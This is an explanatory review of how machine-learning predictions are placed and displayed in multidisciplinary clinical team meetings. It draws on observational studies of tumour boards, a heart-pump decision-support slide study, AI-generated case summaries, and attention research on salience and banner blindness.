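# Showing a machine-learning prediction in multidisciplinary clinical meetings: placement, salience, and the risks of being ignored or slowing decisions

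## Clinical team meetings and what a displayed prediction can do to them

At a scheduled multidisciplinary team meeting, specialists from several disciplines agree a treatment plan for each patient on a list. Cancer services rely on these meetings most heavily and also call them tumour boards. Other fields have their own versions, such as the heart team that chooses between bypass surgery and stents for a patient with several narrowed coronary arteries. Teams usually work from a shared screen, slides or a printed list.

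For some years, developers have been building decision-support tools for these meetings. The tools give clinicians a diagnosis, prognosis or treatment suggestion for a particular patient, and many of the newer ones use machine learning to derive their rules from the records of past patients. Whoever brings such a tool into a meeting has to decide how its output appears in the prediction panel, the part of the slide, screen or printout that shows it. The team may overlook the panel, so that a correct warning changes nothing. The panel may also take up time the meeting does not have, or lead the team to a worse plan than the one it already had. Which of these dangers is greater depends a good deal on how the meetings run.

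### The room, the screen and the people

A cancer team normally includes surgeons, oncologists (who treat with drugs or radiation), radiologists (who read the scans), pathologists (who examine the tissue), specialist nurses and an administrative coordinator. The fullest record of such teams at work is *A multicentre cross‐sectional observational study of cancer multidisciplinary teams* (Soukup, Lamb and colleagues, 2020). The researchers filmed 30 weekly meetings of three British teams, for breast, colorectal and gynaecological cancer, and scored all 822 case discussions.

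In each room, the members sat in a U shape facing two large screens, one for the patient's summary form and one for scans and tissue slides. A surgeon or oncologist typically opened the case in a sentence or two. The radiologist and pathologist reported their findings, and after a short discussion a surgeon, or less often an oncologist, stated the plan. In *Process quality of decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer team meetings*, Hahlweg, Didi and colleagues (2017) watched 29 meetings at a cancer centre in Hamburg, where the team sat in a darkened room with the electronic records on a projector. On average 18 professionals attended, but only four or five took part in any one case.

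Some members of these meetings talk far more than others. Soukup, Lamb and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, transcribed 24 of the filmed British discussions word for word. Surgeons did 47% of the talking on average, specialist nurses between 4% and 15% depending on the team, and coordinators about 1%. Few people lead the decisions, either. In the breast team's transcribed cases, according to *Degrees of Multidisciplinarity Underpinning Care Planning for Patients with Cancer*, a surgeon and an oncologist led jointly 62% of the time and a surgeon led alone in the rest. A prediction panel that the whole room can see may therefore affect decisions mainly through how one or two people interpret it.

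Team members who say little can still change the plan for a patient. In one transcript from the breast team, the surgeons had agreed to reassure a woman with a benign abscess and discharge her, when a nurse asked whether anyone wanted to see the abscess. The team discussed it for three minutes and changed the plan to a clinical review. That exchange alone took longer than the team's average case, which lasted 2 minutes 25 seconds.

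Some members join by video. In the British colorectal team, the pathologist and the oncologist joined from another hospital and did 5% and 1% of the talking. In the other two teams, where everyone was in the room, pathologists did 13% to 21% and oncologists 14% to 28%. The sound often failed, but one team is too few to show that the video link caused the difference. Kee, van der Burgt and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Voice Behavior in Online and Hybrid Multidisciplinary Team Meetings*, observed brain-tumour meetings at two Dutch hospitals, one fully online and one split between two sites. At both, the software could share only one screen, which showed the MRI images, so nobody could check the plan as it was being recorded. At the split hospital, members at the far site had to ask someone to switch on their sound, and sometimes made their point only after the decision. Nurses and junior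 doctors at the online hospital missed the glances they had used to find an ally before objecting.

Video meetings do not appear to be worse than face-to-face meetings overall. *Understanding the effectiveness and quality of virtual cancer multidisciplinary team meetings (MDTMs)*, a review of 13 observational studies, found that they did better in six studies and about as well in four. But video meetings have a single shared window, so a prediction panel has to share it with the scan or push the scan off the screen.

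### Minutes per case, and what goes unsaid

The time available is short, and it varies less between countries than one might expect.

| Meeting | Cases per meeting | Length of meeting | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| British breast team (Soukup and colleagues) | 26 | 1 h 6 min | 2 min 25 s |
| British colorectal team (Soukup and colleagues) | 20 | 1 h | 3 min 2 s |
| British gynaecological team (Soukup and colleagues) | 43 | 2 h 52 min | 2 min 30 s |
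| Hamburg, 11 kinds of cancer meeting (Hahlweg and colleagues) | 11 | 48 min | 4 min 24 s |
| Dutch brain-tumour team, online (Kee and colleagues) | 8–12 | 45 min | roughly 4–6 min |
| Dutch brain-tumour team, two sites (Kee and colleagues) | 15–20 | 1 h | 3–4 min |

Apart from the ranges, these figures are averages, and individual cases vary widely. The British cases ran from six seconds to more than 15 minutes. Meetings are also interrupted. *Factors influencing the quality and functioning of oncological multidisciplinary team meetings* reports one set of observations in which 6 to 11 people walked in or out of each meeting and attendees took 4 to 6 calls. Heart teams have more time per case. *Comparing AI-Driven and Heart Team Decision-Making in Multivessel Coronary Artery Disease* reports about five minutes of presentation and ten of discussion. A panel that takes a minute to read would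 add little to a heart team's discussion, but it would take up close to half the time given to a breast cancer patient in the British study.

Teams present the tumour well but say too little about the patient. In Hamburg, observers gave the case history top marks in 94% of cases, but nobody mentioned what the patient wanted in 86% or the patient's personal or social circumstances in 80%. A quarter of cases ended without a recommendation, and a tenth ended with more than one. Cases were more likely to end without a recommendation when the history or scans were poorly presented. Information about the patient often goes unmentioned even though someone on the team knows it. *Team functioning across different tumour types* describes a Swiss centre where preferences and other illnesses went unreported, although in most cases someone in the room knew the patient personally.

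A prediction tool can use only the data that somebody has entered. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies of AI tools for cancer treatment decisions. In one multi-hospital evaluation, researchers excluded 16.6% of cases because data were missing. When the team and the tool differed in that evaluation, the team's reasons included other illnesses, the patient's age and entry into a clinical trial. If a case presentation leaves out relevant facts, a prediction displayed beside it may be missing the same facts.

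Discussion also gets worse as a meeting goes on. Soukup and colleagues scored each filmed case on the information presented and on how well each discipline contributed. Between the first and second halves of the meeting, the information score fell from 12.3 to 11.6 and the contribution score from 13.1 to 10.6. Members asked about five questions per case instead of seven, even though the later cases were simpler. After allowing for complexity and time pressure, the contribution score dropped slightly with each further decision. The scores rate the process, and they did not check whether patients late on the list got worse plans.

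A break may help. Soukup, Gandamihardja and colleagues (2019), in *Do multidisciplinary cancer care teams suffer decision-making fatigue*, followed one London breast team through 1,335 patient reviews in meetings of about three hours. Without a break, both scores fell in the second half. After the team added a ten-minute break for tea and snacks at the midpoint, the information score held steady and the contribution score rose from 17.7 to 19.9. The benefit is less clear than this rise suggests, because contribution scores without the break had been higher throughout (22.7, then 21.5). The break also coincided with a larger caseload and shorter reviews, which fell from an average of three minutes to just over two. It is a fair guess that a tired team also reads a panel less carefully, so trying out a display on the first few patients of the day would test it under the easiest conditions.

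### What the tool puts on the screen

A prediction model uses recorded facts about a patient, such as age, tumour stage and blood results, to produce an estimate. The simplest estimate is a probability, such as a 20% risk of dying within a year of surgery. Some tools sort patients into risk groups, as in the simulated colorectal meetings of *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, where the team saw a risk group beside the case notes. Others suggest a treatment.

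A predicted probability is useful only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predictions match observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of dying within a year and about 20 of them die, it is well calibrated at that level. If 35 die, the model has made surgery look safer than it is. If 8 die, it has made surgery look more dangerous than it is, which can discourage teams from operations that most patients would survive.

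Calibration describes how well predictions match outcomes across groups of patients, so the death of one patient with a 20% risk does not show that the model was wrong, and a team cannot judge a model from the few cases it remembers. Calibration is also not enough, because the model must give higher figures to patients at higher risk. In a clinic where 20% of patients die, a model that showed "20%" for everyone would match the overall death rate but would not help the team decide whom to operate on. A model that is well calibrated in the hospital that supplied its data may also be poorly calibrated in another hospital with older or sicker patients.

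### Four cases

A prediction can agree or conflict with the team's own assessment, and it can be right or wrong. It is right if it supports the better plan for the patient, given what anyone could have known at the time. Suppose a team would operate on anyone whose one-year risk of death is below 30%, and it has judged a patient fit for surgery, but the panel shows a risk of 45%. If about 45 in 100 similar patients die within a year, the team was mistaken, but if about 20 do, the team was right and the prediction is misleading.

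A disagreement between the team and the prediction is useful if the team was wrong and false if the team was right. The table shows what happens in each case when the team ignores the panel, spends time on it, or follows it.

| Case | Team ignores the panel | Team spends extra minutes on it | Team follows the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, both right | No loss | Time wasted | No change of plan |
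| Agreement, both wrong | The error stands, as it would have anyway | Helps only if the discussion turns up something new | The error stands, with more confidence behind it |
| Useful disagreement (tool right, team wrong) | The error stands when the panel could have stopped it | Time well spent | A bad plan becomes a better one |
| False disagreement (tool wrong, team right) | No loss | Time wasted | A good plan becomes a worse one |

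Ignoring the prediction does harm in only one row, the useful disagreement, which is also the row where delay is clearly worthwhile. In a false disagreement, delay does harm because it takes time from other patients, but persuasion does far more harm because it replaces a sound plan. The new plan would usually go ahead, since Schweiger, Grössmann-Waniek and colleagues (2026) found in *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* that clinicians carried out between 64% and 96% of meetings' recommendations.

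The difficulty is that a useful and a false disagreement look exactly the same on the screen. Some invented figures show what follows. In 100 cases, tool and team disagree on 20; the team is wrong in 8 of these and right in 12. Say the team switches to the tool's plan in half of the useful disagreements and a quarter of the false ones. Then the net gain is

(8 × 0.5) − (12 × 0.25) = 4 − 3 = 1 patient.

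If each disagreement also adds three minutes, the 100 cases take an extra hour, or about 20 minutes per meeting at the British average of 33 cases. If the team could better tell good advice from bad, and switched in 6 of the 8 useful disagreements and 1 of the 12 false ones, the net gain would be five patients for the same hour. Researchers call accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong appropriate reliance. In this example, it helps patients more than getting the team to follow the tool more often. The calculation counts every patient equally, but real decisions do not, because a needless major operation and a missed chance of cure are different harms.

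It also explains why both easy-to-miss and hard-to-miss panels have defenders. An easy-to-miss panel, like the one a research group built into slides for meetings about implanted heart pumps, has little disadvantage in the three rows where ignoring it does no harm. A prominent panel catches more useful disagreements, but it invites automation bias (following a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any) and, if it is often wrong, alert fatigue, in which people respond less and less to warnings.

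The four cases also don't cover every situation. When three or more treatments are on offer, the tool and the team can disagree and both be wrong. When a meeting ends without a recommendation, as in a quarter of the Hamburg cases, a prediction has no team view to contradict.

Most published evaluations cannot show how often each case occurs. The studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed report how often a tool's recommendation matched the team's decision, a guideline or usual practice, with rates from 23.2% to 99%. When the comparison is with the team's decision, every disagreement counts against the tool, even if the team was wrong. Some disagreements were clearly due to the tool. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system, matched a South Korean team's decisions in 64.2% of advanced colorectal cancer cases until the health system began to pay for newer biologic drugs. The tool continued to favour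 the older regimens, and the match rate fell to 20.3%.

The figures also do not show what a team does when it sees the output. Dhiman, Haque and colleagues (2026) point out in *Development and Feasibility Evaluation of an Edge AI as Medical Device System* that researchers mostly test tools for these meetings on referral letters or tidied case summaries rather than live discussion.

Most evidence on clinicians using AI comes from people working alone, typically a doctor who reads a scan or case file with and without the tool. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Expertise also matters. In one American comparison in Wu and colleagues' review, breast cancer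 specialists agreed with Watson for Oncology 80.8% of the time whether or not they saw its advice, while agreement among other oncologists rose from 62.5% to 87.9% once they saw it. In a team meeting, both kinds of doctor see the same display, and the specialist usually speaks first.

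## Putting the prediction on the meeting slide: the heart-pump study

Designers have to choose when a team will see a prediction, and in what medium, before they settle the size or wording of the panel. In *Unremarkable AI*, Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019) describe in unusual detail how they made that choice for a tool to help teams decide whether to implant a ventricular assist device, a mechanical pump that does part of the heart's work. The pump is the only chance of a longer life for many people with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant. Many patients die soon after the operation, though, so predicting how a particular patient would do with the pump could help a team judge who is likely to benefit.

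### Why the team meeting, and why a slide

Developers have offered hospitals decision-support tools for decades, but clinicians have mostly not used them. The reviews that Yang and colleagues cite attribute this more to poor fit with clinical work than to poor accuracy. A typical tool is a separate program, and its designers assume that clinicians will notice they need help, go to a computer, open it and trust its answer.

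Little of that held in the three heart-pump programmes that Yang's group studied in fieldwork published in 2016. Physicians there regarded most patients as textbook cases who moved through a standard series of treatments, so they felt no need for a computer's opinion. They made decisions on ward rounds, in corridor conversations and in the team meeting, seldom in front of a screen. Nurse practitioners, social workers and the programmes' coordinators, whom the researchers call mid-level clinicians, used the computers, while cardiologists and surgeons decided on treatment. Physicians also trusted a colleague's suggestion far more than a computer's.

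The researchers concluded from this that senior physicians should come across the prediction in their normal work, because they would never go looking for it. The prediction should also be easy to ignore in routine cases, yet noticeable enough to slow the team down when it contradicted them. The researchers called this approach "unremarkable", after earlier research on household technology that fits people's routines so closely that they stop noticing it.

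The weekly team meeting was the natural place to show the prediction. Most of the people involved in the decision attend, they are there to reach a joint view, and a computer is already running. Regular meetings are common at American heart-pump centres because the law requires a multidisciplinary approach. Outside these meetings, clinicians told the researchers, they "just talk on the fly", with no records in hand and usually without the mid-level staff.

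However, senior physicians choose which patients the team discusses, and the meeting influenced decisions more in some hospitals than in others. A prediction on a meeting slide cannot help patients who are never discussed, and it may come too late for those whose surgeon decided before the meeting.

The group designed a generator that would automatically pull a patient's information from the electronic record and lay it out on a slide, which the team could project or print. This would also save the staff who prepare the meeting work that the hospitals cannot bill for. In two of the hospitals that later took part, people with little or no medical training did this job. They left almost everything in for fear of omitting something important, and physicians complained about amateurs. Staff would have had a reason to want such a slide even without a prediction on it.

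The slide had the patient's personal details on the left, with links to the social and financial evaluations, and the test results in the centre, sorted by type. The prediction was in the top-right corner, beside a summary of the patient's history. It was a small line chart of the predicted chance of survival, with the most likely causes of death, such as kidney failure or right-sided heart failure. A cardiologist and a nurse practitioner helped refine it.

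The researchers expected that if the chart matched the team's view, people would glance at it and move on, and over time they would come to trust it. If it conflicted, everyone in the room would see the conflict, and the senior physicians would feel some pressure to explain their reasoning. A junior member who disagreed with them could point to the chart without having to claim to know better.

The software has no record of what the team thinks, so the chart has the same size and position whether or not it matches their view. Somebody has to read it to discover a conflict. A team that has learned to skip the chart for routine patients may also skip it when it conflicts with their view, which is the case the designers included it for.

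### Three hospitals and two invented patients

The researchers wanted to observe the slide in use at real implant meetings. None of the three American hospitals they approached would allow it for patients then under consideration, because the slide might sway a life-or-death decision. One would not let them observe its meeting. The clinicians were busy and agreed to review only one design, with no later revision. Privacy rules also kept real patient data off the mock-up, so the cardiologist and the nurse practitioner had to invent patients. They found it hard to make up dozens of test results that were consistent with one another, so they combined disguised details from their former cases.

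The study relied mostly on interviews of at least an hour each with nine senior cardiologists and surgeons and eight mid-level clinicians. At two of the hospitals (A and C), a physician helping with the study also presented an invented case at the team's meeting with the chart on display. *Two Case Studies of Experience Prototyping Machine Learning Systems in the Wild* (Yang, 2019), a short workshop paper, reports that teams at all three hospitals used the tool in their implant meetings. The full paper gives a more modest and exact account, which is the one to rely on.

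Nobody interviewed objected to having a prediction in the meeting, and the researchers saw no sign that physicians felt threatened by it. One senior physician said that a model draws on thousands of cases, while a physician has seen about a hundred and gives too much weight to the last three. Another said that a more factual view can help when the team likes a patient, because a patient refused a pump will usually die. In Spice (2019), *CMU Researchers Make Transformational AI Seem "Unremarkable"*, a news report from the researchers' university, Yang recalls that mid-level staff "loved this", whereas physicians were less enthusiastic and doubted that anyone could judge the design without a working system and real patients. However, clinicians may approve of a tool in an interview and still not use it. Hospital C's record system already held four other prediction models for heart-pump patients,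 but its clinicians never used them because each one required somebody to enter all of a patient's data by hand.

The rooms mattered as much as the attitudes. Hospital A met around a 40-seat table in an old boardroom, with a portable, low-resolution projector at one end. Physicians sat nearest the screen, nurses in the middle and social workers at the far end. Most people were too far away to read the projection, whose text was small, so they leafed through bulky printouts of the record, and only those near the screen joined the discussion. A small chart in the corner of that projection would have reached hardly anyone except the senior physicians. (Whether the back row can read a slide is something a buyer can work out in advance from text height and distance.)

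Hospital C had printouts and a large projected display that most people could read. During the meeting, a nurse practitioner with more than five years in the job ran the computer, opening and enlarging whatever part of the record the speaker needed. Many more people spoke there, and everyone voted on each patient. At hospital B, cardiologists and surgeons led and nobody voted. It employed its own statisticians, and its physicians did research on risk models, yet those physicians described themselves as "very minimalist" about using a model for their own decisions.

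Hospital C had also shown a prediction in its meetings before. Its cardiologists chose a model that had held up in five randomised trials, and a nurse practitioner typed in the data for every patient. They stopped a year later because two journal articles had reported that the models were "horribly mis-calibrated". A slide generator would have solved the problem of manual data entry, but not the team's loss of trust in the prediction.

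### One estimate, opposite conclusions

Every participant saw the same two invented patients with the same survival estimates. Some took the estimate to mean that a pump would be futile, and others that the team should operate at once, while there was still a chance. A few called the chart meaningless, saying that any candidate's chart would look much the same.

Part of the trouble may be that the chart, as the researchers describe it, forecast only life after an implant, while the decision depends on how that compares with life without one. For example, a patient might have a 40% chance of surviving a year with the pump. If the chance without it is 5%, the operation offers a great deal, but if it is 35%, the patient goes through major surgery for very little. A clinician who sees only the 40% has to estimate the other figure from experience, and two clinicians may estimate it differently.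 People also differ in how much suffering they think a small chance is worth, and no chart would remove that difference.

The word "now" caused confusion too. The forecast assumed that the surgeons implanted the pump that day, with the patient in the condition shown on the slide, but teams almost never operate on the day of the meeting. In one example, the forecast gave a life expectancy of 21 days after the operation. Clinicians asked whether the 21 days ran from the meeting or from the surgery, and whether they could wait. They could not tell from the chart, because by the time of surgery the patient would have new test results and therefore a new forecast. A display for such decisions has to show which treatment the estimate assumes and the point from which it counts time.

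Clinicians also asked whether the forecast already accounted for their best efforts, and which of the factors behind it they could treat to improve the patient's odds. But a model like this one picks up features that correlate with survival and may not cause it. An abnormal blood result may predict death only because it reflects how ill the patient is, in which case correcting it would not help. When the researchers raised this distinction, clinicians agreed that it was essential, but they seemed to assume that any proper tool already handled it.

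Others doubted that a forecast for one person was possible. They took the output for an average, and some thought it unethical to apply population statistics to an individual's treatment. A collaborating cardiologist advised against the label "VAD projections" (VAD stands for ventricular assist device) because colleagues would try to prove a projection wrong. The cardiologist expected less argument if the chart were presented as what had happened to 100 similar patients.

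Some factors that influence the decision are not in the patient's record. Surgeons mentioned their observed-to-expected ratio, which divides the number of deaths among a team's patients by the number that a risk model predicted. Insurers and Medicare, the American public programme for older people, monitor this ratio. One surgeon explained that after several high-risk patients die, a team has to take on some lower-risk patients before it can accept another high-risk one. Some surgeons added that for heart operations with an official risk model, meetings had come to centre on the model. A chart in the corner of the slide may not stay unremarkable for long if people outside the meeting start using it to evaluate the team.

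### Why the corner remains untested

To learn whether the corner was the right place for the chart, the researchers needed to see a team pass over it when it matched their own view and stop when it did not. They could observe neither, because the patients were invented and the teams formed no view of their own. Physicians said they could not judge a patient without seeing and talking to the person, and social workers pointed out that they had never met the family. A long, awkward silence followed each presentation.

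With no real patient to discuss, people talked about the model. They asked where it came from, and explaining this took a long time, longest with those who knew statistics. When clinicians learned that no clinical trial had validated it, they told the researchers they were wasting the team's time. Some called it unethical even to discuss the output, and one compared it to a crystal ball. They wanted a model published in a good journal, tested nationally across several centres and then checked against their own hospital's patients. So the chart got far more attention than a corner chart would get in a normal week, for reasons unrelated to its placement. The study also had no second layout for comparison.

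Yang and colleagues describe the resulting circular problem. Clinicians would not judge the display without a validated tool behind it, but nobody can validate the tool on new patients without a working display. There are partial solutions, such as running the tool on live cases while hiding its output from the people who decide. The 2019 study used none of them, so it is good evidence about rooms, routines and the questions clinicians ask, but it does not show whether a small chart in the corner is better or worse than a large one in the middle.

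The researchers also interviewed six physicians from other fields, including paediatric surgery, orthopaedics and obstetrics. All worked in areas that hold similar meetings, typically about very ill patients for whom surgery is a last option, so the slide could plausibly be used there too. But the heart-pump participants had helped to find these six physicians, and none of the six used the slide in a meeting, so the interviews show only that other fields hold similar meetings.

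### Case summaries written by AI

One part of the design, the generator, has since reached routine use. Stanford's thoracic (chest cancer) tumour board now sees a case summary that a language model has written from the patient's record. Ellis-Caleo, Keyes and colleagues, in *Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board*, began with a process that still needed much manual work and displayed its summaries live in the meeting. They then compared several automatic methods with summaries by physicians, put the final version into service and kept monitoring it. These summaries cover the patient's history and do not forecast anything, but they take up the same screen and the same two or three minutes as a prediction would.

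Another Stanford group went further in *VISTA Architect* (Kiiskinen, Fries and colleagues, 2026). They built a system that reads the whole record once, in advance, and turns it into a timeline of the illness, with each event linked to the note or report it came from. Clinicians can then open an overview, the timeline, a draft note for the meeting or a chat window. The group estimates that each clinician spends about 15 to 30 minutes preparing one case by hand. The system prepared the cases of 30 patients in about 2.2 minutes of computing time, which excludes the time clinicians need to check the results.

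Checking is still necessary. The researchers scored 15 facts that a thoracic team needs, such as the tumour type, earlier surgery and allergies, for each of 1,180 patients, and 96.4% were correct. The remaining 637 entries are about one for every two patients, or eleven in a meeting covering 20 patients. Many may be trivial, but a wrong allergy or a missed metastasis is serious.

Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator does a similar job with a group of cooperating AI agents. Clinicians use it in Microsoft Teams, and it can pass its output to Word or PowerPoint, so that output may well end up on a meeting slide. Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, tested its patient-history agent on 71 cancer patients. The agent's summaries at least partly covered 94% of the facts rated most important. On a stricter measure they scored 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.66 when the agent had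 only generic instructions. Because the instructions made this much difference, a hospital adopting such a tool should test it with the exact instructions it will use.

The best figures on clinicians' time come from the Mayo Clinic. In *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator*, five physicians returned 57 survey responses on summaries for breast, liver and biliary, and brain tumour meetings. Cancer doctors in training spent on average 13.6 minutes less per patient reviewing a summary than writing one, which would save about four and a half hours over a list of 20 patients. The true saving may be smaller, because some reviewers may already have known the cases. The summaries also tended to be wordy, and some links to the source documents did not work reliably. Wordiness is a bigger problem on a slide than in a summary read at a desk, because it takes up reading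 time in the meeting and leaves less room for other content, including a prediction panel.

A summary may also get less scrutiny than it needs. Li, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Future of AI in Clinical Collaboration*, had 16 oncologists prepare cases with Microsoft's general assistant, Copilot, and with the Healthcare Agent Orchestrator. The oncologists were often too confident in the summaries but sceptical of the treatments that the AI recommended. Links to sources and a record of the agents' steps did not bring their trust into line with what the systems could do. The study is small and covers preparation, not the meeting itself. Still, the pattern makes sense, because specialists expect to argue with a recommendation as they would with an opinion, but may read a summary as if it were the patient record.

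The team judges the prediction against the case as it appears on the slide, so if an AI summary leaves out the patient's kidney disease, a correct warning may look absurd. If the prediction model takes its inputs from the same faulty extraction, the prediction will be based on the same error and nothing will alert the team. Anyone who shows a prediction beside an AI summary should take the model's inputs from the original record where possible and ask someone who knows the patient to check the summary before the meeting.

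### Slide, printout, application or record system

None of these studies compared media head to head. What they do offer is a fair amount of incidental experience with each.

| Medium | What it does well | Where it fails | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected slide | Puts the prediction in front of the whole team with no extra step | Small print is lost at a distance; the content dates from whenever staff made the slide | Hospital A's table could not read the projector; most of hospital C's could |
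| Printout | Each person reads at their own pace, wherever they sit | Out of date once printed; easily grows into a thick pile; no use to members who join by video | Hospital A relied on it; hospital C used it alongside the screen |
| Separate application | Has room for detail, and clinicians can ask it questions | Someone has to decide to open it; in the meeting it displaces whatever is on the screen | Clinicians have rarely used stand-alone prediction tools; newer AI assistants help before the meeting |
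| Record system | Holds the latest results and the source documents | Cluttered, and slow without a practised operator | Hospital C's operator searched it live; its built-in models went unused because they needed manual entry |

For most teams, the sensible starting point is a slide filled in automatically from the patient record, with paper copies where some attendees cannot read the screen. Senior physicians will then see the prediction during the meeting, and staff will avoid the typing that contributed to the failure of hospital C's earlier tools. A separate application is better suited to the days before the meeting, when someone has ten minutes to question a result.

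The record system is most useful as the source of the slide's data. Staff at hospital C arrived more than 40 minutes early to set up the computer, projector and remote connections, and few teams have an operator with five years' practice at finding information during the discussion. But a slide made on Monday for a Thursday meeting will miss Wednesday's blood results, which may change the forecast for patients this ill. The panel should therefore show the date of its data, and someone should regenerate the slide on the morning of the meeting.

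## Position, size and salience: whether the team sees the prediction

A team can miss a prediction that is on its slide. Whether people look at it depends on where it appears, how much it stands out and what they have come to expect from it. Once they look, their ability to read it depends mainly on letter size and viewing distance.

The studies of position tested pilots, students and individual doctors in a simulator. None compared two layouts in a clinical team meeting, so advice on where to put the panel has to be inferred. Advice on letter size is better supported, because eyesight works the same way in a meeting as elsewhere.

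### What draws the eye

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and colleagues built a model of where people look when they have several things to watch. They named it SEEV after its four terms:

- **Salience** is how strongly an item stands out from its background.
- **Effort** is how far the eyes or head must move to reach it.
- **Expectancy** is how often something new appears there.
- **Value** is how much the information matters to the task in hand, and what it costs to miss it.

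Effort puts people off looking, and the other three attract them. The contributions add up, and each has its own weight:

attention to an area = (a × salience) − (b × effort) + (c × expectancy) + (d × value)

Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, report that the model accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how pilots of small aircraft divided their gaze between areas, and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. They extended it to predict whether a pilot would notice something unexpected, such as another aircraft on the runway. In the extended model, the eye settles on two points a second, and an event counts as missed if the gaze has not landed on it within 7.5 seconds. They compared its predictions with pooled results from cockpit simulations, in which pilots missed 32% of unexpected events on average. The predicted miss rate was within 14 percentage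 points of the observed rate in all six conditions they compared.

An average case in a British cancer meeting lasts 2 minutes 25 seconds, so someone looking at two points a second could look at nearly 300 things. To notice a prediction panel, people need a reason to look away from the scan, the speaker or their own notes more than they need extra time.

Designers control salience and effort directly, but expectancy builds up over weeks of use. In the cockpit studies, pilots missed 50% of events outside the window when the event was the first surprise of the session, but 23% when something had already gone wrong. Differences between the studies' displays may explain part of that gap, and for events on the instrument panel an earlier surprise made no difference. The pattern is still worrying for meetings, because the first useful warning after months of agreement may be the easiest to miss.

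A brighter panel only partly solves the problem of teams overlooking the prediction. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that the task and the surrounding display also affect whether people notice an alert, although guidance on warning systems puts most weight on how much the alert stands out.

### Three places for the panel

The SEEV model covers whether people look at an item, but not whether they can use it once they do. For that, Wickens and Carswell set out the principle in *Proximity compatibility principle* (1995) that displays used for the same task or mental operation should appear close together to the viewer. Items can appear close because they are physically near each other or because they share a colour or an axis.

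The designer of a prediction panel therefore has to ask what the team will compare the prediction with. This is usually a treatment that somebody is about to propose, or the choice between two treatments. The table applies both ideas to three placements. Its entries are inferred from the model, and nobody has measured them in a meeting.

| | Small chart in the corner | Panel beside the proposed treatment | Separate slide |
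|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Low | Moderate | High, as nothing else is on the screen |
| Effort | Short eye movement, longer if the scans are on another screen | Almost none for anyone reading the plan | None for viewers, but someone has to change the slide |
| Expectancy | Falls if the chart usually agrees with the team | Helped by the plan, which differs for each patient | People know it is coming, and may use it as a pause |
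| Value | Clear only to someone who already has a doubt | Clear, because it bears on the decision at hand | Clear, but it interrupts the discussion |
| Comparison with the evidence | Near the history, far from the treatment | Close to the treatment | From memory |

The panel does best beside the proposed treatment, but teams often hear the plan only at the end of the case, so the slide may have no proposed treatment to put the panel beside. The slide could instead list the options under consideration and show the forecast for each next to its name, which would also supply the comparison that the heart-pump chart lacked. However, the slide would then name treatments before anyone has spoken, which could influence the discussion.

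A separate slide is the surest way to get the team to see the prediction. But if it takes ten seconds per patient, it adds five and a half minutes to a meeting of 33 cases. It also replaces the scan and test results on the screen just when the team needs to weigh the prediction against them. The slide makes more sense as a backup that the person at the computer opens when somebody asks for detail.

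A corner chart is easiest to miss in rooms with two screens, where one shows the patient summary and the other the scans. While the radiologist is talking, everyone is looking at the scans, so a chart in the far corner of the other screen is far from where they are looking.

Putting the prediction on top of the scan would bring the two together, but items placed too close can hide one another. This is a concern with head-up displays in cockpits, which project flight data onto the pilot's forward view so that the pilot need not look down. In the pooled studies, pilots with a head-up display missed 36% of unexpected events outside, compared with 27% for pilots without one.

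### The habit of skipping the edges

Frequent web users learn to ignore the places where advertisements appear, a habit known as banner blindness. Owens, Palmer and Chaparro (2014), in *The Pervasiveness of Text Advertising Blindness*, tested this with 54 American psychology students, who searched for facts on a 29-page website about travel in Hawaii. Some answers were in the main text and others were in text advertisements at the top of the page or down one side. Students could see every answer without scrolling and had 105 seconds per task.

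Participants succeeded on 88% of tasks when the answer was in the main text, 56% when it was in the top advertisements and 37% when it was in the side advertisements. The heart-pump slide showed the prediction chart in its top-right corner, and web users most expect advertisements on the right-hand side.

The researchers also tested whether students missed the advertisements because of their position or appearance. Some students used a version of the site with the side advertisements and navigation menu swapped. They still missed the advertisements, and their success rate over all tasks was 53.5%, compared with 67% on the ordinary layout. They also reported more mental effort. Moving the advertisements somewhere unusual therefore did not get them noticed, and it made the rest of the page harder to use.

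These percentages will not carry over to clinical slides, which have no advertisements and whose viewers know that somebody put the panel there for a purpose. But the habit behind them might, because people learn which parts of a familiar page are useful and keep skipping the others, even when something useful appears there. The corners of hospital slides often hold a logo, a date or a confidentiality notice, so clinicians may mistake a prediction in a coloured badge there for part of the template.

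It would be safer to put the panel inside the block of clinical content, in the same typeface as the test results, and keep it in the same place every week. If a team later finds a better position, moving the panel once should cause little disruption. Owens and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were slower to find a menu that had moved, but only on the first attempt. Moving the panel from case to case to attract attention would probably do more harm than good.

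### When the cue is too strong

Designers who worry that a panel will be neglected tend to make it bigger, redder and more central. In aviation, this can lead to attentional tunnelling, in which pilots keep looking at a compelling display while something important happens elsewhere. A "highway-in-the-sky" display, for example, draws the planned route on the instrument panel as a path for the pilot to follow. It makes steering easier, and pilots watch it closely. In the studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled, pilots missed 55% of surprising events outside the cockpit with this display and 33% without it.

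A large number in the middle of a slide might similarly hold a team's attention, so that people discuss the 45% risk and nobody asks about the shadow on the scan or the patient's wish to avoid surgery. How likely this is remains unknown. A pilot has one continuous task and often no second person to check, whereas a team has several people who could notice what the others miss. But most people in the room may look where the one or two who lead the decision are looking.

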